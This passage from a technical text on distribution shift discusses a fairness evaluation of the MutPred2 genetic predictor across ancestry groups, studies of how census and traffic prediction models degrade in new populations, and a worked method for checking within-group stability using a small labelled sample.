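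Accuracy is also harder to measure in use than on collected data. If doctors order a confirmatory test only for patients the model flags, the hospital can calculate the model's precision but not how many ill patients it misses. A spurious attribute that makes ill patients look healthy to the model would cause these unobserved errors. To detect them, the hospital would have to test a random sample of the patients the model did not flag.

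### A genetic predictor across ancestry groups

Field data can also be unrepresentative because of how researchers obtained the labels. De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues used the Gaussian mixture method described earlier to examine this problem in clinical genetics. They evaluated MutPred2, a program that scores missense variants, genetic changes that replace one amino acid in a protein. A high score means the variant is likely to be pathogenic, or disease-causing.

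The labelled variants came from ClinVar, a database of variants found in patients. ClinVar has more data on well-studied disease genes and frequently sequenced populations, and often omits the patient's ancestry for privacy reasons. The unlabelled variants came from gnomAD, a database of the general population that records how common each variant is in different ancestry groups. Of the 3,061,576 variants extracted from gnomAD, 1,458,756 had this ancestry information, and the study used the 851,704 that appeared in only one ancestry group.

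De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues reduced MutPred2's description of each variant to 16 numbers and modelled the pathogenic and benign classes each as a mixture of eight subtypes. They then reweighted the ClinVar variants to match each ancestry group in gnomAD and compared non-Finnish Europeans, the largest group, with four others. The table shows the largest gap they found on each measure.

| Measure | Comparison group | MutPred2 score threshold | Europeans | Comparison group's rate |
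|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogenic variants detected | African/African American | 0.829 | 56.6% | 55.5% |
| Benign variants wrongly flagged | African/African American | 0.737 | 6.8% | 6.3% |
| Flagged variants that are pathogenic (precision) | Middle Eastern | 0.737 | 84.0% | 82.0% |

Of the 36 comparisons, 15 were statistically significant after correction for multiple testing, but all the gaps were below 2.1 percentage points. De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues conclude that the evidence of unfairness is minimal. All three rates were higher for Europeans in every comparison, so the researchers suggest that a slightly lower threshold for the other groups might reduce the gaps in detection and false alarms.

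Precision also depends on how common pathogenic variants are. MutPred2 could have the same detection and false-alarm rates in both groups and still show the two-point gap in precision if the ratio of pathogenic to benign variants were about 15% higher among Europeans.

The study does not show that biased sampling distorted earlier fairness estimates for MutPred2. ClinVar lacks ancestry labels, so the study had no uncorrected estimate to compare with the corrected one. The large errors reported earlier for uncorrected estimates came from simulations. The study also had no true rates against which to check the corrected estimates.

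A consistency check raises doubt about these rates. The odds that a flagged variant is pathogenic equal the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate, multiplied by the ratio of pathogenic to benign variants. At the 0.737 threshold, the detection rate for Europeans must be between 56.6% (the rate at the stricter threshold) and 100%. With the published precision and false-alarm rate, this implies that 26% to 39% of the European variants are pathogenic, which seems high for a database of the general population. If the method mistook some benign subtypes for pathogenic ones, all three rates could be wrong, though the gaps between groups might be less affected.

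### How often the relation between inputs and labels changes

Census and traffic records allow broader comparisons because the same variables are available for many places and years. In *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (2023), Liu, Wang and colleagues used five such datasets to study whether accuracy falls because the inputs change or because the same inputs have different labels. A diagnostic from *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) splits a drop in performance into the parts due to each cause.

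Liu and colleagues examined 169 pairs of training and new populations with large drops in accuracy. They attribute the drop mainly to a changed relation between inputs and labels in at least 80% of the pairs. They then selected seven pairs with different patterns for detailed tests.

| Prediction | Training population → new population | Larger source of the drop |
|---|---|---|
| Income of at least $50,000 | California → Puerto Rico | Relation, by far |
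| Changed address within a year | Mississippi → Hawaii | Relation, by far |
| Taxi ride of at least 30 minutes | New York City → Bogotá | Relation, by far |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | Relation |
| Severe traffic accident | California → Oregon | Relation |
| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 → 2017 | Inputs |
| Income of at least $50,000 | Mostly younger → mostly older Californians | Inputs, by far |

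The researchers created the last shift themselves by reversing an 80:20 split between two age groups. It is the only one known to be a pure change in group frequencies.

Liu and colleagues compared 22 learning methods, trying 200 combinations of settings for each method on each pair. Decision-tree ensembles such as XGBoost were competitive in six of the seven cases. Their accuracy dropped about as much as that of other methods, so their advantage probably came from fitting the original population better. Methods for imbalanced data, which used XGBoost as their base model, did not clearly improve on it. DRO methods did well in some cases and poorly in others.

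These results are weak evidence against Group DRO and resampling in general, because the only group labels these methods used were sex or, for the traffic data, the hour of the day. The pacemaker experiment showed that balancing by sex does not help if the harmful correlation involves something else. But developers often have no better labels, so the results may be a realistic guide to what they can expect.

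### When a missing attribute looks like a changed relation

The relation between inputs and labels can change without violating within-group stability. In Waterbirds, the probability that a blurred bird on water is a waterbird falls from 85% to 22%, although the images within each group stay the same. In the genetic model of De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues, the probability of disease given the input can also change, although only the proportions of subtypes and classes shift.

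Between California and Puerto Rico, the relation between inputs and income changed most for college-educated people in fields such as business and education. Liu and colleagues suspected that language was a cause, since Puerto Ricans mainly speak Spanish, so they added English proficiency to the inputs. This substantially reduced the loss due to the changed relation and improved accuracy in Puerto Rico for all 22 methods.

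Suppose that in both California and Puerto Rico, among people with the same recorded education and occupation, 70% of those who speak English well and 30% of the others earn at least $50,000. If 95% of these people speak English well in California and 30% do in Puerto Rico, the share earning at least $50,000 is 68% in California and 42% in Puerto Rico. The relation between education and income would therefore appear to change if a model's inputs left out English ability, but including it would show that only the frequency of English speakers had changed.

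At least 80% of the drops come mainly from changed relations. This is therefore strong evidence against assuming covariate shift, as the size-bounded worst-case method of Duchi and colleagues does. Some of these changes may be mixture shifts in an attribute that nobody recorded, so the finding does not show how often within-group stability fails. An attribute that explains one shift may also not explain another. English proficiency, for example, made no significant difference when Liu and colleagues moved the Californian model to South Dakota.

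In genetics, both the frequency of a variant and its relation to the outcome can change between populations. De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues note that polygenic risk scores, which add up the estimated effects of many common variants, often transfer poorly between ancestry groups. Some variants are more common in some populations than in others. Populations also differ in the length of haplotype blocks, the stretches of DNA that people inherit together, and this affects the estimates. A variant that usually accompanies a harmful one in one population may be a weaker sign of risk in another, and changing its assumed frequency would not correct its estimated effect.

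### Checking stability with a small labelled sample

A practitioner can test within-group stability by labelling a random sample of the new population with both class and attribute. Let $a_g$ be the classifier's accuracy in group $g$ on held-out data from the original population, and $a'_g$ its accuracy in that group in the new population. The change in overall accuracy then has two parts:

$$\underbrace{\sum_g (\beta_g-\alpha_g)\,a_g}_{\text{changed frequencies}} + \underbrace{\sum_g \beta_g\,(a'_g-a_g)}_{\text{changes inside groups}}.$$

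If within-group stability holds, the second part is zero apart from sampling error. The table shows an invented example with 250 labelled cases from a new hospital.

| | Original share | New share | Original accuracy | Accuracy in the new sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority group | 95% | 70% | 95% | 88.0% (154 of 175) |
| Minority group | 5% | 30% | 70% | 61.3% (46 of 75) |
| Overall | | | 93.75% | 80.0% (200 of 250) |

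If only the group frequencies had changed, accuracy would have been 87.5%. The change in frequencies therefore accounts for 6.25 points of the 13.75-point drop, and changes within the groups account for the other 7.5.

The majority group's drop is more than four standard errors if the original accuracy is known precisely, so sampling error could not easily explain it. The minority group's drop is larger, at 8.7 points, but is only 1.6 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. It would take about 172 minority cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop from 70% to 60% with a two-sided test at the 5% level. If the minority made up 5% of the new population, that would mean a random sample of about 3,400 cases.

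Practitioners can also use the same sample to check the proportions that EM estimates from unlabelled data. With 250 labelled cases, an observed minority share of 30% has a standard error of about 2.9 points. If EM put the share at 50%, sampling error would be unlikely to explain the difference. Practitioners should then suspect poor calibration or a change inside the groups, and not use the EM estimate to correct predictions.

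A group's accuracy can stay the same even when its cases have changed, because gains on some cases can cancel losses on others. A stricter test is to train a second classifier to distinguish old cases from new ones within the same group. If it does better than chance on held-out cases, the inputs have changed. The change may still be harmless, as with a difference in image brightness that does not affect the original model's predictions.

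If stability fails, importance weighting cannot fully correct the training objective. For a fixed classifier with group risks $R_g$ in the original data and $R'_g$ in the new population, the weighted training risk differs from the true risk by $\sum_g \beta_g(R'_g-R_g)$, even when the target proportions $\beta_g$ are exactly right. Prior correction has a similar problem, and worst-group accuracy on the original data no longer guarantees a minimum accuracy in the new population.

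A small target sample can also help improve the model. In the move from California to Puerto Rico, Liu and colleagues found that choosing settings by accuracy on target data substantially improved DRO and tree-based methods. Choosing by average accuracy, by the gap between subgroups or by worst-group accuracy on Californian data made little difference. The final test should use different cases from those used to choose settings, since the chosen model would tend to look better on those cases than it is.

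Liu and colleagues also compared two ways of choosing 250 labelled training cases from Puerto Rico. For five standard learning methods, drawing all the cases from the part of the population where the relation had changed most worked better than sampling the whole population at random. But finding that part requires labelled data from Puerto Rico, so a practitioner would probably have to start with a random sample and then collect more cases where the model's errors are concentrated.
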